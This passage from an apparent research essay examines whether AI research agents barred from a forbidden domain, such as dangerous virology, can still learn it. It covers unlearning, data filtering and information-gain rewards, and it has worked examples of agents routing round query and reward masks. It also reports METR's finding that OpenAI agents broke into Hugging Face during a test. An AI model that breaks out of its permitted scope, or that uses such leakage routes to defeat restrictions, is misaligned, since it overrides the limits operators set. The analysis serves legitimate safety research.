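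On Gemma, deleting all the support changed every neighbouring answer and reduced the model's score on a test of general reasoning from 81% to zero. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage but left more of the chains intact. On Qwen, the trade-off was milder, and deleting the targets alone disrupted most of the chains. This is probably because some targets were links in other targets' chains, and one broken link breaks a chain.

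Ordinary facts are less tightly connected than these results suggest, because Wang and colleagues chose the facts with the most supporting chains. The disruption score also measures whether the links survive, not whether anyone could infer the target. But the results show that a well-connected fact can have dozens of routes leading to it, and that closing them all without damaging nearby knowledge is hard.

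### Models that have never read about a field

Unlearning damages a finished model, so some of the harm to neighbouring knowledge may come from crude methods. A cleaner test is to train a new model on text that leaves out the subject. If the remaining fields revealed most of the missing one, the new model should still answer many questions about it correctly.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons. Their filter first finds documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The strict version deletes all of these documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version, which they used only for the last stage of training, deletes only those that a classifier labels as being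 on the forbidden subject.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a public multiple-choice test, whose questions are harmless but indicate whether a model has the surrounding expertise. The models trained on filtered text had little of this knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The models evidently couldn't use the remaining text to reconstruct what the filter had removed.

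However, the filter also removed permitted knowledge, which can raise the irreducible uncertainty. The researchers chose to delete too much rather than too little, and a list that includes words like "pathogen" will also catch a lot of ordinary microbiology. A research system free to study harmless pathogens would have access to much of what these models never saw.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to filter medicine out of the training data while keeping the neighbouring field of biology. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and compared deleting whole documents with deleting single tokens (words or parts of words). Deleting tokens could remove a medical aside from an article on another subject and keep the rest of the article.

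With token filtering, the largest models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their free-form answers to consumer health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct as an ordinary model's. Their scores on multiple-choice questions about biology and other subjects did not noticeably decline. The researchers calculated that an ordinary model could predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

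The gap between those two figures suggests that much of what a filtered model seems to infer from a neighbouring field may instead be learned from leftover fragments of the forbidden one. Both versions of the filtering left biology in the training text, so either could have let a model infer medicine from biology. But document filtering also left stray medical passages in documents about other things, and the models trained that way knew far more medicine. Rathi and Radford recall a similar surprise with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that was trained on English text but picked up some basic French from the occasional phrases quoted in English documents.

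Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. Its effect is measured against an unfiltered model, which learns more medicine from medical text as it grows, so a filtered model can become better at inference and still fall further behind. This result is consistent with the finding that GPT-4 infers hidden facts better than GPT-3.5.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the split between medicine and biology with a more sensitive measure. Small models often score near chance on exams whether or not they know the material, so the paper measured the probability a model gives to the correct answer, reported as a loss that rises as this probability falls. The table shows how much the loss increased, relative to an unfiltered model, in the paper's largest models, which have about 1 billion parameters. In the third row, training also included regular steps that pushed the model away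 from predicting medical text, which the paper calls suppression.

| Training | General knowledge | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Document filtering and suppression | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

Filtering out medicine did make the model worse at biology, even with token filtering, where Rathi and Radford had seen no noticeable effect on exam accuracy. With either kind of filtering, the loss on biology rose about a third as much as the loss on medicine, while the loss on general knowledge barely changed (own working). This also hints at spillover, because mutual information is symmetric. If a model that lacks medical knowledge is worse at biology because the two fields share information, then biology should also reveal something about medicine.

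The hint is weak because some of the damage to biology is direct. The document filter removed a fifth of all the training text, which must have included a good deal of biology. Suppression gives a somewhat cleaner comparison, since it adds pressure against medicine without removing any more text. It more than tripled the damage to medicine but increased the damage to biology by only a third. In the smallest model (113 million parameters), suppression doubled the damage to biology. Larger models may keep the two subjects more separate internally.

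Later training on the missing subject can restore what these models lack, so their ignorance lasts only as long as nobody supplies the material.

### Overlap inside the model

A model might represent related fields in similar ways, and several researchers have looked for this directly. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, recorded the internal state of a 14-billion-parameter model as it was about to answer questions on hazardous biology and on ordinary virology. They reduced each state from 5,120 numbers to two, one for each of the two directions in which the states varied most. On the resulting map, 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous biology questions.

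A model they had trained simply to refuse hazardous questions also refused 97 of the 166 virology questions, so the overlap has practical consequences. The overlap is weaker evidence that the answers are related, because a model can represent two questions similarly when they share vocabulary, even if knowing one answer reveals nothing about the other. A two-dimensional map can also hide differences that the other 5,118 dimensions would show.

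*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) argues that benign and hazardous knowledge share much of their representation but are partly separable. In four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the activity that benign questions produced in certain late layers was concentrated in about 8% of the available dimensions. Ronchetti tried to remove hazardous abilities without harming benign ones by confining the changes to the remaining dimensions. Accuracy on the matched benign questions stayed at or near 100%, but removal worked much better in some models than in others. Compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9% in one model, but only from 30.6% to 23.3% in another.

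### Why some secrets leak and others don't

The models in these studies could identify a hidden city from distances, but they could not reconstruct medicine from biology. The difference is probably due to the kinds of questions involved. A city's location follows from its distances to other cities by a rule the model has already learned, and a sibling relationship follows from two parent-child relationships in the same way. Medical exam questions are often about particulars, such as which drug doctors try first or the result of a certain trial. Someone could understand biology very well and still not know these, because they depend on choices and events that biology does not determine.

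A forbidden domain probably contains both mechanisms that it shares with permitted fields and facts unique to it, such as the feature that no permitted virus has. Low scores on a test that mainly covers those unique facts are therefore weak evidence of how well a model could infer the shared mechanisms.

Failures to infer something are also weaker evidence than successes. When a model names the hidden city, we know that the permitted data contained enough information to identify it. When a model fails to answer a medical question, either the information wasn't there or the model didn't manage to extract it. There is good reason to suspect the second explanation for the filtered models, because most of them are small by current standards and they were tested without doing any research first. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the hazardous information when someone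 put it in the prompt, as a search tool might do. An AI scientist that can reason at length, run calculations and check its conclusions might get much more out of the same permitted facts.

The largest difference between these models and an AI scientist is that the models were given text by researchers and did not choose experiments in order to learn something. Biological writing covers what biologists found interesting, so it may not include the measurement that would reveal the most about a particular forbidden question, but an agent with a laboratory could make that measurement.

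Choosing which facts to read can greatly increase how much a learner finds out about F (own working). Suppose there are 100 permitted facts, the ten from the earlier example and 90 that have nothing to do with F. A passive learner that reads 20 facts at random typically finds two of the relevant ones and gets 0.14 bits about F. A learner that reads only the ten relevant facts gets 1.66 bits, more than eleven times as much from half as many facts. We can't tell from studies of passive learners which of the two an AI scientist would resemble, because that depends on what its reward leads it to choose.

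## When does an agent prefer experiments close to the forbidden domain?

An AI scientist has a reason to choose the ten facts connected to F over the other 90 only if it gets more reward for learning them. That depends on how the reward counts information that two questions share.

Suppose the AI can run one of two permitted experiments. The adjacent experiment is the familiar one on the harmless virus, which gives 1.16 bits about P and 0.245 bits about F. The remote experiment measures the survival time R of a plant virus unrelated to the other two, with the same starting variance of 1 and the same error variance of 0.25. It gives 1.16 bits about R and nothing about F. (All the figures for viruses in this section are own working.)

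If the operators reward the agent for everything it learns from permitted experiments, the reward is the joint reward I(P,F;Y), which also includes R when the remote experiment is an option. By the chain rule, the joint reward for the adjacent experiment is I(P;Y) + I(F;Y|P), and the second term is zero because the experiment measures only P. The 1.16 bits about P already include the 0.245 bits about F, so the joint reward counts them only once. Both experiments therefore score 1.16 bits, and the agent is indifferent between them. If it chooses the adjacent one, it learns about F only as a side effect.

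The agent's indifference offers little protection, because even a small advantage can break the tie. If the test for the harmless virus were slightly more accurate, the agent would choose the adjacent experiment every time. It would do so because of the accuracy, however, so an equally accurate test for the plant virus would restore the tie.

### Counting shared information twice

Operators might also keep a list of open questions and, after each experiment, add up how much the AI has learned about each one. This is convenient because each question can be graded separately. If F is on the list, perhaps because someone copied the list from a virology textbook, the agent receives the summed reward I(P;Y) + I(F;Y). The adjacent experiment now scores 1.41 bits and the remote one still scores 1.16, so the agent chooses the adjacent one because of what it reveals about F.

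The agent will even accept a worse experiment to get this bonus. It still chooses the adjacent experiment when the error variance there rises from 0.25 to about 0.37. It then learns only 0.94 bits about the harmless virus, when the remote experiment would have taught it 1.16 bits about the plant virus. The operators get about a fifth less permitted knowledge than they could have had, along with some forbidden knowledge.

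When there is only one permitted question, the agent's preference for adjacent experiments soon fades. The bonus falls to 0.03 bits for a second adjacent measurement, and the total bonus can never exceed the 0.32 bits found earlier. The preference lasts longer when many permitted facts bear on F. If an agent could measure all 100 facts from the earlier example equally well, it would start with the ten connected to F under a summed reward, but would have no reason to favor them under a joint reward.

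How far ahead the agent plans also matters. In the example of the two proteins, the form of either one alone reveals nothing about F, but the two together determine it. An agent with a summed reward that looks only one experiment ahead expects no extra reward for studying the first protein. If it plans two experiments ahead, it expects 3 bits from this pair and only 2 from a pair of unrelated proteins, so it prefers the pair that reveals F. Under a joint reward, both pairs are worth 2 bits.

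### Experiments that depend on both viruses

Replacing the summed reward with a joint one removes this preference, but the joint reward can create a different one. So far every permitted experiment has depended on F only through P. Some permitted experiments depend on F directly. Suppose a public health laboratory measures how long viral material lasts in wastewater, using a test that can't tell the two relatives apart. Nobody handles the dangerous virus on purpose, so a query mask might well let this through. The result is

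Y = P + F + noise

Now let P and F be independent, with the error variance still 0.25. The variance of Y is then 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, and the joint reward is ½ log₂(2.25/0.25) = 1.58 bits. Only 0.42 of these bits concern P, and the other 1.16 are I(F;Y|P), which was zero for the adjacent experiment.

| Experiment | Bits about permitted questions | Bits about F | Joint reward | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
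| Remote | 1.16 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Adjacent (correlation 0.6) | 1.16 | 0.245 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| Wastewater (P and F independent) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.85 |
| Wastewater (correlation 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.89 | 1.95 |

In the third row, the joint reward is almost twice the summed one. The agent learns the total of the two survival times quite precisely but doesn't know how to divide it between the viruses, since a high total could be due to either. The joint reward counts what the agent learns about the total, while the summed reward counts only what this reveals about each virus separately. An agent with a joint reward therefore prefers the wastewater to a clean measurement of P, even though it learns much less about P that way, and would keep preferring it until the error variance of the wastewater test reached twice that of the clean one. An agent with a summed reward prefers the clean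 measurement. When P and F are correlated, as in the last row, the agent prefers the wastewater under either reward.

The wastewater result also reveals more about F if the agent later measures the harmless virus alone. The agent can then subtract its estimate of P from the total, which raises its information about F from 0.42 to 0.84 bits.

An agent with a joint reward prefers experiments close to the forbidden domain more strongly as it uses up the permitted questions. After ten clean measurements of P, an eleventh is worth 0.07 bits, while the wastewater experiment is worth 1.17 bits, of which only 0.01 concern P. Unless the operators keep supplying new permitted questions, the most rewarding experiments left will be the ones that depend on the forbidden domain.

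All these scores come from the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. An agent that wrongly believes two fields are connected may prefer experiments that teach it nothing about F, and a real connection that the agent overlooks does not affect its preferences. MacKay similarly warned in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) that criteria of this kind assume the agent's set of hypotheses is correct.

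### Rewards for parameters and rewards for predictions

MacKay's paper derives three criteria from three answers to the question of what a learner should gain information about. Researchers in active learning now use all three, mostly to decide which examples a person should label for a model. The most common is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, which pays for information about the model's parameters θ:

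BALD = I(θ;Y)

In the virus example the parameters are the survival times, so BALD is the same as the joint reward. BALD has no list of target questions from which an operator could remove F. It rewards information about any parameter, however little that parameter matters to the task. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case in which the goal is to predict a smooth function on the interval from 0 to 1, but the learner takes measurements further and further from that interval. As it does so, the BALD score grows without limit while the information gained about the interval shrinks to zero.

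BALD can also lead a learner to the border of a forbidden domain for reasons unrelated to F. For a Gaussian process with constant noise, BALD picks the permitted point the learner is most uncertain about (own working). Points at an edge don't have measured neighbours on all sides, so they tend to stay uncertain for longest. Bickford Smith and colleagues observed that BALD tends to choose points at the extremes of the available range. A query mask creates a new edge along the forbidden domain, and the learner may experiment there simply because the area is unfamiliar.

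Bickford Smith and colleagues propose an alternative, the expected predictive information gain or EPIG. It pays for information about the answers Y* to a chosen set of target questions, averaged over the set:

EPIG = average of I(Y*;Y) over the target questions

EPIG is an average over a set of questions, so it ranks experiments in the same order as a summed reward. Its treatment of the forbidden domain depends on which questions are in the set. If the set contains P, R and F, the adjacent experiment scores higher than the remote one, as it does with the scorecard. If it contains only P and R, the two tie, and EPIG acts as a reward mask. If it contains only F, the adjacent experiment scores 0.245 and the remote one zero, so the agent selects permitted work entirely for what it reveals about the secret.

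As with Hübotter and colleagues' learner, the targets may lie outside what the learner can sample. Bickford Smith and colleagues mention cases in which privacy, ethics or commercial secrecy prevents anyone from labelling the examples of interest. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal, 2021) gives the example of complex human proteins whose structure is hard to measure, which a learner could study through simpler proteins that crystallise more easily. Learning about inaccessible targets in this way is useful when the obstacle is practical. But if the labels are off limits because someone wants the answers kept private, a learner that targets them is working to defeat the restriction.

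Researchers who don't know the target questions often draw them at random from the pool of candidate experiments. Under a query mask, that pool contains only permitted experiments, so the reward excludes F by default. The reward includes F again if someone uses a broader collection, such as a catalogue of all known viruses, to represent what the AI should be able to predict.

Bickford Smith and colleagues found in 2023 that the choice between BALD and EPIG had a large effect, although their models were small. In a simple two-dimensional classification task with 100,000 candidates and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did far worse than random selection, while EPIG performed well. On three standard datasets, EPIG beat or matched BALD. Its advantage was clearest when the model only had to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG kept most of this advantage even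 when it drew its target questions from the whole pool. The experiments measured accuracy on the intended task and did not involve a forbidden domain. They suggest that specifying which questions matter can steer a learner away from irrelevant ones, at least when those questions have little to do with the target.

Kirsch and colleagues also study a joint version, JEPIG, which rewards information about the whole set of answers. It counts shared information once and can never exceed BALD. Maximising EPIG doesn't always maximise JEPIG. Kirsch and colleagues argue that it does, because EPIG minimises an upper bound on the uncertainty that JEPIG measures, but lowering an upper bound need not lower the quantity it bounds. With P and F as the target questions, EPIG selects the clean measurement of P and JEPIG selects the wastewater, as the third row of the table implies. In their tests on handwritten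 digits, JEPIG did better than EPIG. They suspect this is because EPIG scores each question separately.

A reward that adds two information terms may count their shared information once or twice, depending on how the terms are defined. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (Hvarfner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) adds an EPIG term to a BALD term. Its EPIG term measures how much the data would reveal about predictions if the model's hyperparameters, such as how smooth the function is, were already known. By the chain rule, the two terms with equal weights therefore add up to a joint reward. If the EPIG term didn't treat the hyperparameters as known, the sum would count the overlap twice.

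### What current research systems reward

Most AI research agents don't receive a reward for information. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that systems such as The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve search within problems that people have defined, and that agents with a memory of past attempts still choose their actions by task reward. The agent in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) also has a set task, which is to recover one hidden mechanism, such as an altered law of gravity, with as little error as possible. The task might still lead these agents close to a forbidden domain, but they aren't rewarded for becoming less uncertain about it.

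The clearest exception is *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), a system built to choose its own hypotheses about a dataset. Before each test, it queries a language model up to 30 times on whether the hypothesis is true, and it repeats the queries afterward with the results included. It turns the two sets of answers into probability distributions and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, known as Bayesian surprise. The result counts as a surprise only if the average belief crosses 50%. For example, if 24 of 30 answers are "true" before the test and 3 of 30 are "true" afterward, the average belief falls from 78% to 45%, which counts as a surprise (own working). The search receives one point per surprise and returns more often to lines of inquiry that have produced many.

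Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods. About two-thirds of its surprises also surprised people with advanced degrees in science or engineering, so the reward tracks something that matters to researchers.

This reward doesn't exactly match either the joint or the summed form. An experiment earns credit only for the hypothesis it tests, so a test of P earns nothing for what it reveals about F, and a query mask that blocked every hypothesis about F would also block the reward for it. However, the system asks for its initial belief given only the wording of the hypothesis. If it tests two related hypotheses, it can therefore earn full credit for the second even when the first test has largely settled it, which counts their shared information twice over a run. A test of a hypothesis about wastewater would also earn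 full credit, no matter how much of what it revealed concerned the dangerous virus. If experiments on permitted topics close to a forbidden one often gave surprising results, the search would keep returning to those topics.

*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and McCallum, 2026) presents a later version that corrects the double counting. It updates the initial beliefs with evidence from earlier hypotheses, so a result the system could have predicted no longer counts as a surprise. In the first virus example, where each question had a yes-or-no answer, settling P and then F would be worth 1 + 1 = 2 bits with fixed beliefs but 1 + 0.47 = 1.47 bits with updated ones, which is the joint information. Across five domains, the new method accumulated 31% more surprise on average than the original search when both were scored against updated beliefs.

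*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), a method designed to help language models ask better questions, uses expected information gain more directly. The designer names one target, such as the identity of a person in a game of 20 Questions. The system drafts several questions, estimates how much each would reveal about the target given the answers so far, and asks the one with the highest estimate. This raised the success rate in the game by 37 percentage points on average compared with simply prompting the model. Because the system recalculates the gain after every answer, it doesn't count the same information twice. Whether it favors experiments that reveal F depends on the target. If the target is P, information about F adds nothing to the reward in itself. If the target is "how these viruses survive", the reward covers P and F together, and a wastewater experiment becomes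 attractive.

Amayuelas and colleagues describe two more systems whose actions depend on what they expect to learn. WorldLLM keeps a set of hypotheses in plain language and did best when rewarded for its own prediction error, so it resembles the entropy-seeking agent more than the information-seeking one. SENSEI explores where its world model is uncertain, much as BALD would.

In these systems, people limit where the agent can look mainly through what they give it. AutoDiscovery's instructions confine it to the supplied dataset but don't forbid any topic within it, and BED-LLM's procedure has no step that rules out a subject. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues say they remain cautious about open-ended discovery systems without sufficient guardrails. For now, a dataset of school results or fish populations leaves little room for dangerous discoveries. The form of the reward will matter more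 once such a system has a laboratory, or a dataset that covers a whole field.

Operators can test a system for this preference without looking inside it. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest offering an agent several actions of similar value to its task, checking whether it prefers the most informative, and then removing the reward for information to see whether the preference disappears. Operators could adapt this test to check for an incentive to learn F by offering pairs of permitted experiments that differ only in their spillover. Matching the pairs is difficult. In the virus example, a difference of 0.22 bits in permitted knowledge is enough to offset the incentive to learn F, so a modest error in estimating how much the agent would learn from each experiment could hide a real preference or create the appearance of one.

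## If only permitted knowledge is rewarded, does forbidden knowledge lose its value?

In the virus example, a reward mask removes every preference that the joint and summed rewards created, because it pays only for information about permitted questions. When the two survival times are independent, the wastewater test, which measures P and F together, falls from 1.58 bits to 0.42. A clean measurement of the harmless virus still earns 1.16, so the agent now prefers that. The adjacent experiment ties with the remote one again, and the wastewater test no longer gains an advantage as the permitted questions run out. (All the figures for viruses in this section are own working.)

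The mask doesn't reduce the spillover, and knowing F can still help the agent earn its reward for P, as the wastewater test shows.

### Learning F in order to learn P

Suppose the laboratory has no clean test for the harmless virus, perhaps because nobody can grow it, and has to test wastewater instead. One test gives 0.42 bits about P. Repeating it averages out the measurement error but never separates P from F, so wastewater tests alone can't give the agent more than 0.5 bits about P, however many it runs.

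Suppose a third virus, also harmless, has the same kind of shell as the dangerous one, so that both survive equally long. A test of the third virus therefore measures F, again with an error variance of 0.25. The operators permit this test, but it earns no reward because the third virus isn't on their list of questions and the result alone gives no information about P. (If the virus were on the list, the mask would indirectly reward learning F.) The test still reduces the variance of F from 1 to 0.2, and the agent can then subtract its estimate of F from the wastewater total. This leaves P plus an error with a variance of 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, so the agent's information about P is ½ log₂(1.45/0.45) = 0.84 bits.

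| Experiments | Bits about P (rewarded) | Bits about F (not rewarded) |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater once | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Wastewater twice | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Wastewater, unlimited repeats | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Third virus once, wastewater once | 0.84 | 1.27 |

An agent that plans two experiments ahead will therefore study F to learn P. It gains more information about F than about P, even though the operators reward only information about P. It also learns almost three times as much about F as it would have from two wastewater tests.

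The most that knowledge of F could add to a single wastewater test is

I(P;Y|F) − I(P;Y) = 1.16 − 0.42 = 0.74 bits.

If the agent knows F exactly, the wastewater test is as informative as one that F doesn't affect. The agent would give up any other work worth less than 0.74 bits to be told the forbidden answer before running the test.

This kind of incentive can exist without a reward for information. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to do this mainly to understand how the test was scored, although nobody was rewarding them for information gain.

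### How far ahead the agent has to look

An agent that looks only one experiment ahead sees no reward in testing the third virus, so it starts with the wastewater. In this example, that delays its study of F by only one experiment. Once the agent has a wastewater result, it knows the total fairly well, so anything it learns about F also gives it information about P. The test of the third virus is now worth 0.42 bits, while a second wastewater test is worth only 0.03. The short-sighted agent therefore runs the same two experiments as the one that plans ahead, but in the opposite order.

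A short horizon gives lasting protection only if the mixed experiment also reveals nothing about P by itself. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) gives the standard example, which has the same structure as the earlier one with two proteins. Here, let P and F be independent yes-or-no questions about whether each virus survives drying, each with a 50% chance of "yes", and let the mixed test report only whether the two answers differ. Either that result or F alone leaves P at 50%, but together they determine P. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore has no reason to take the first step. An agent that looks two steps ahead expects to gain a full bit about P, and it must learn the whole forbidden answer to get it.

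Operators could try to keep the agent's horizon short, but a reward mask can make a short-sighted agent a much worse scientist. Krause and Guestrin prove that choosing one experiment at a time collects at least 63% of the best possible total if the results are independent of one another once the target is known. With a joint reward, the target is P and F together. Once both are known, the results of the wastewater test and the third virus differ from their expected values only through separate measurement errors, so the condition holds. With a reward mask, the target is P alone. Both results still depend on the unknown F, so the guarantee no longer applies. This gives operators a reason to let the agent plan further ahead.

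Researchers already train systems that plan over a whole experiment. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, trained neural networks in simulation to choose each step of an experiment based on the results so far. The training objective counted information from the full sequence of results, but only about chosen target parameters. It averaged over all other unknowns, as a reward mask averages over F.

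In one of their simulations, the network controls a drug infusion for 24 hours and receives an hourly measurement of the drug's concentration in the body. The targets are two rates that describe how the body absorbs the drug. How fast the body clears the drug is not a target. The network starts every patient with the same pulse of the drug, then resumes dosing earlier in patients who clear it quickly than in those who clear it slowly. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu attribute this adaptation to the objective, because the most informative schedule for studying absorption depends on clearance.

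The network therefore uses knowledge that it wasn't rewarded for gaining. The simulation doesn't show that it gives anything up to get that knowledge, because the opening pulse may be the best way to start measuring absorption, and clearance may become apparent along the way. The evidence is also only a qualitative comparison of dosing schedules. By the definitions used here, knowing clearance has value to the network, but it is unclear whether the network would run an experiment just to learn clearance.

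### When F has no bearing on permitted results

Knowledge of F is useless to the agent, whatever its horizon, if F is independent of everything in the permitted domain and no permitted result depends on it. Learning F then changes neither what the agent believes about P nor how it interprets any experiment. Unfortunately, spillover is also zero under these conditions, so the structure of the world guarantees that a reward mask leaves no incentive to learn F only where permitted research would not leak F anyway.

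If F affects no permitted result directly but is correlated with P, as in the original virus example, permitted experiments can teach the agent about F only by teaching it about P, so they give it no separate reason to pursue F. But with a correlation of 0.6, knowing F exactly would provide 0.32 bits of information about P, so an agent with access to a library would have a reason to look F up. A query mask that covers only experiments would not prevent this.

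When F is correlated with P and also affects the wastewater, testing the third virus gives an immediate reward of 0.245 bits, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead has some incentive to do it. But because the two survival times tend to rise together, a high wastewater total is also a better sign of a high P, and separating F from P matters less. Testing the third virus and then the wastewater gives 1.10 bits about P, compared with 1.06 for two wastewater tests, so the advantage of studying F shrinks from 0.39 bits to 0.04. A closer relationship between the two viruses therefore increases the spillover but weakens this particular reason to seek it.

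### When ignorance of F makes the agent wrong

Not knowing F can lead the agent to a wrong answer about P, as well as slow its learning. Statisticians call an unknown like F a nuisance parameter, because it affects the data but isn't what the learner is trying to find out. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, study a learner that always picks the next experiment with the highest expected target information gain. This is the information the learner expects to gain about its target parameters after averaging over the nuisance ones. If P is the target and F is the nuisance, the agent's reward under a mask is exactly this quantity.

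The actual gain can be negative even though the expected gain can't. Suppose the harmless virus survives exactly as long as the agent expected (P = 0), while the dangerous one survives two standard deviations longer than expected (F = 2). The wastewater total will be about 2. The agent doesn't know which virus is responsible, so it attributes part of the excess to each and estimates P at 0.89. It expected to gain 0.42 bits about P, but it loses 0.67 bits on average, measured by how much probability it gives the true value. Sloman and colleagues call this negative interference, where data move the learner's beliefs about the target away from the truth.

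Repeating the wastewater test increases the agent's loss. After two wastewater tests the average loss is 0.79 bits, because the agent has become more confident in the same mistake. If it instead tests the third virus first and then the wastewater, its estimate of P is about 0.28 and it gains 0.21 bits.

Sloman and colleagues write the actual gain as the difference between two errors:

actual gain = D − D*

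D measures how far the learner's overall prediction of the result is from the actual result. D* measures the same distance for the prediction the learner would make if it knew the target's true value. In the example, a learner that knew P was 0 would expect a wastewater total near 0, so a total of 2 would surprise it more than it would surprise one unsure of P. D* is therefore larger than D, and the gain is negative.

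Theorem 4.5 sets an upper limit on the actual gain and shows that the limit falls as D* rises. The theorem requires a smoothness condition on how predictions change near the true target value. Theorem 4.8 shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the nuisance can move without limit in at least one direction and D* grows faster than D beyond some point. The wastewater test meets these conditions. If F were 4 instead of 2, the loss would be 3.7 bits. No finite number of wastewater tests would be guaranteed to correct such an error, whatever the value of F.

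Theorem 4.11 considers a remedy that replaces part of the learner's beliefs about the nuisance with the true distribution. If the original beliefs caused negative interference, the lowest value the theorem allows for D* falls as the share of truth rises. Sloman and colleagues conclude that accurate estimation of the nuisance is critical to reducing the problem. The theorems support this conclusion but don't guarantee it in every case, because one lowers a minimum for D* and the other raises a maximum for the gain, and the actual values could move differently. The virus example is consistent with the conclusion.

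To see how common the problem is, they simulated three kinds of learning problem and drew 10,000 sets of true parameter values for each from the learner's own prior beliefs. Negative interference occurred in 42% of cases when the learner estimated one coefficient in a linear model, 25% when it inferred a person's preferences from choices, and 58% when it estimated how smooth a function was. They deliberately made the linear problem hard by correlating the nuisance variables. The 58% figure is less reliable because its numerical errors were larger. In that problem, the learner also used two fixed measurement points instead of choosing the most informative ones. In the wastewater test, negative interference occurs in about 21% of cases, and testing the third virus first reduces this to less than 1%.

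These percentages are consistent with an expected gain that is never negative, because the gains in the other cases outweigh the losses. So a learner can be right on average about which values are likely and still be misled in a large minority of cases.

### Who wants the agent to learn F?

Sloman and colleagues' learner is greedy, meaning that it looks only one experiment ahead. It takes an experiment that informs it about a nuisance parameter only if it also expects that experiment to inform it about the target. Sloman and colleagues show that accuracy requires knowledge of the nuisance parameters, not that the learner pursues that knowledge. An agent that trusts its own beliefs also doesn't expect to be misled on average. Its reason to test the third virus is the 0.42 bits it expects to learn about P, and the size of the possible error gives it no additional reason.

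The operators have more reason to worry about errors. If they check the agent's answers about the harmless virus and find many wrong, they will want an agent that deals with F. They may train it on problems with known answers and reward accuracy, which would favour agents that investigate whatever is confusing their measurements. Or they may change the reward directly.

Sloman and colleagues offer a reward for that purpose. They describe a dilemma in which a learner with a limited budget must divide its experiments between the target and the nuisance. For the second task they propose the expected likelihood information gain, defined as

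expected likelihood information gain = I(P,F;Y) − I(P;Y)

By the chain rule, this equals I(F;Y|P), the part of the joint reward that the reward mask removed. A clean measurement of P scores 1.16 bits on the target and zero on the nuisance, while the test of the third virus scores the reverse. Sloman and colleagues suggest alternating between the two rewards. That is sensible for a statistician whose nuisance is an instrument's calibration, but with a forbidden F it would reward the agent for learning the secret.

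### Ways to separate P from F

Accuracy might not always require learning the nuisance. *Proxy-informed Bayesian transfer learning with unknown sources* (Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski, 2024) considers a learner that uses data from many settings to make a prediction in a new one. For example, it might estimate a treatment's effect on a new patient from the records of clinics of unknown quality. The method weights each past observation by its relevance, so the learner doesn't need accurate prior beliefs about each clinic's quality. How well this prevents the data from misleading the learner depends on how well the weights reflect relevance.

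An AI scientist could use a similar method if F affected some permitted results more than others. For instance, it could give little weight to wastewater from places where the dangerous virus is common. This wouldn't help in the example above, because every wastewater result contains the same F, so changing the weights can't separate F from P. The method also still requires learning about the unknowns in the new setting, using indirect evidence much like the test of the third virus.

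Another approach is to adjust the reward so that the agent avoids experiments in which nuisances matter. In *Learning What Matters*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for robots that learn physical quantities such as friction by interacting with their surroundings. Leaving a parameter out of the objective doesn't stop it from affecting how much information the robot's actions yield, so their method selects parameters the robot can identify and suppresses the influence of the rest on the objective. They report that the suppression improved performance by about 22% in navigation and manipulation tasks. They also guarantee that the result stays within a constant factor of an ideal objective covering all the parameters, but only if the nuisances have limited influence and are loosely coupled to the parameters of interest. In the wastewater test, P and F affect the result equally, so the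 agent can't suppress one without losing the other.

A clean test of P solves the problem more directly. In two of the simulations by Sloman and colleagues, the nuisance had little or no effect in the experiments with the highest expected target gain. A reward mask likewise draws the agent towards tests that isolate P, if it has any. Even if the agent knows F exactly, a wastewater test is no more informative about P than a clean test with the same error variance. So if both tests cost the same, the agent gains nothing from learning F.

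However, the price of the clean test matters. The best combination of three tests of the other kinds gives 1.01 bits about P, less than the 1.16 bits from one clean test. Four such tests, two on the third virus and two on wastewater, give 1.19 bits. If a clean test costs as much as four of the others, an agent with a fixed budget will learn slightly more about P by going through F, and it will also learn 1.65 bits about the dangerous virus.

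## Can a penalty stop the leakage?

A reward mask pays nothing for forbidden knowledge, but the agent still acquires it and may still want it as a means to permitted knowledge. Operators could go further and charge the agent for it:

reward = I(P;Y) − λ · I(F;Y)

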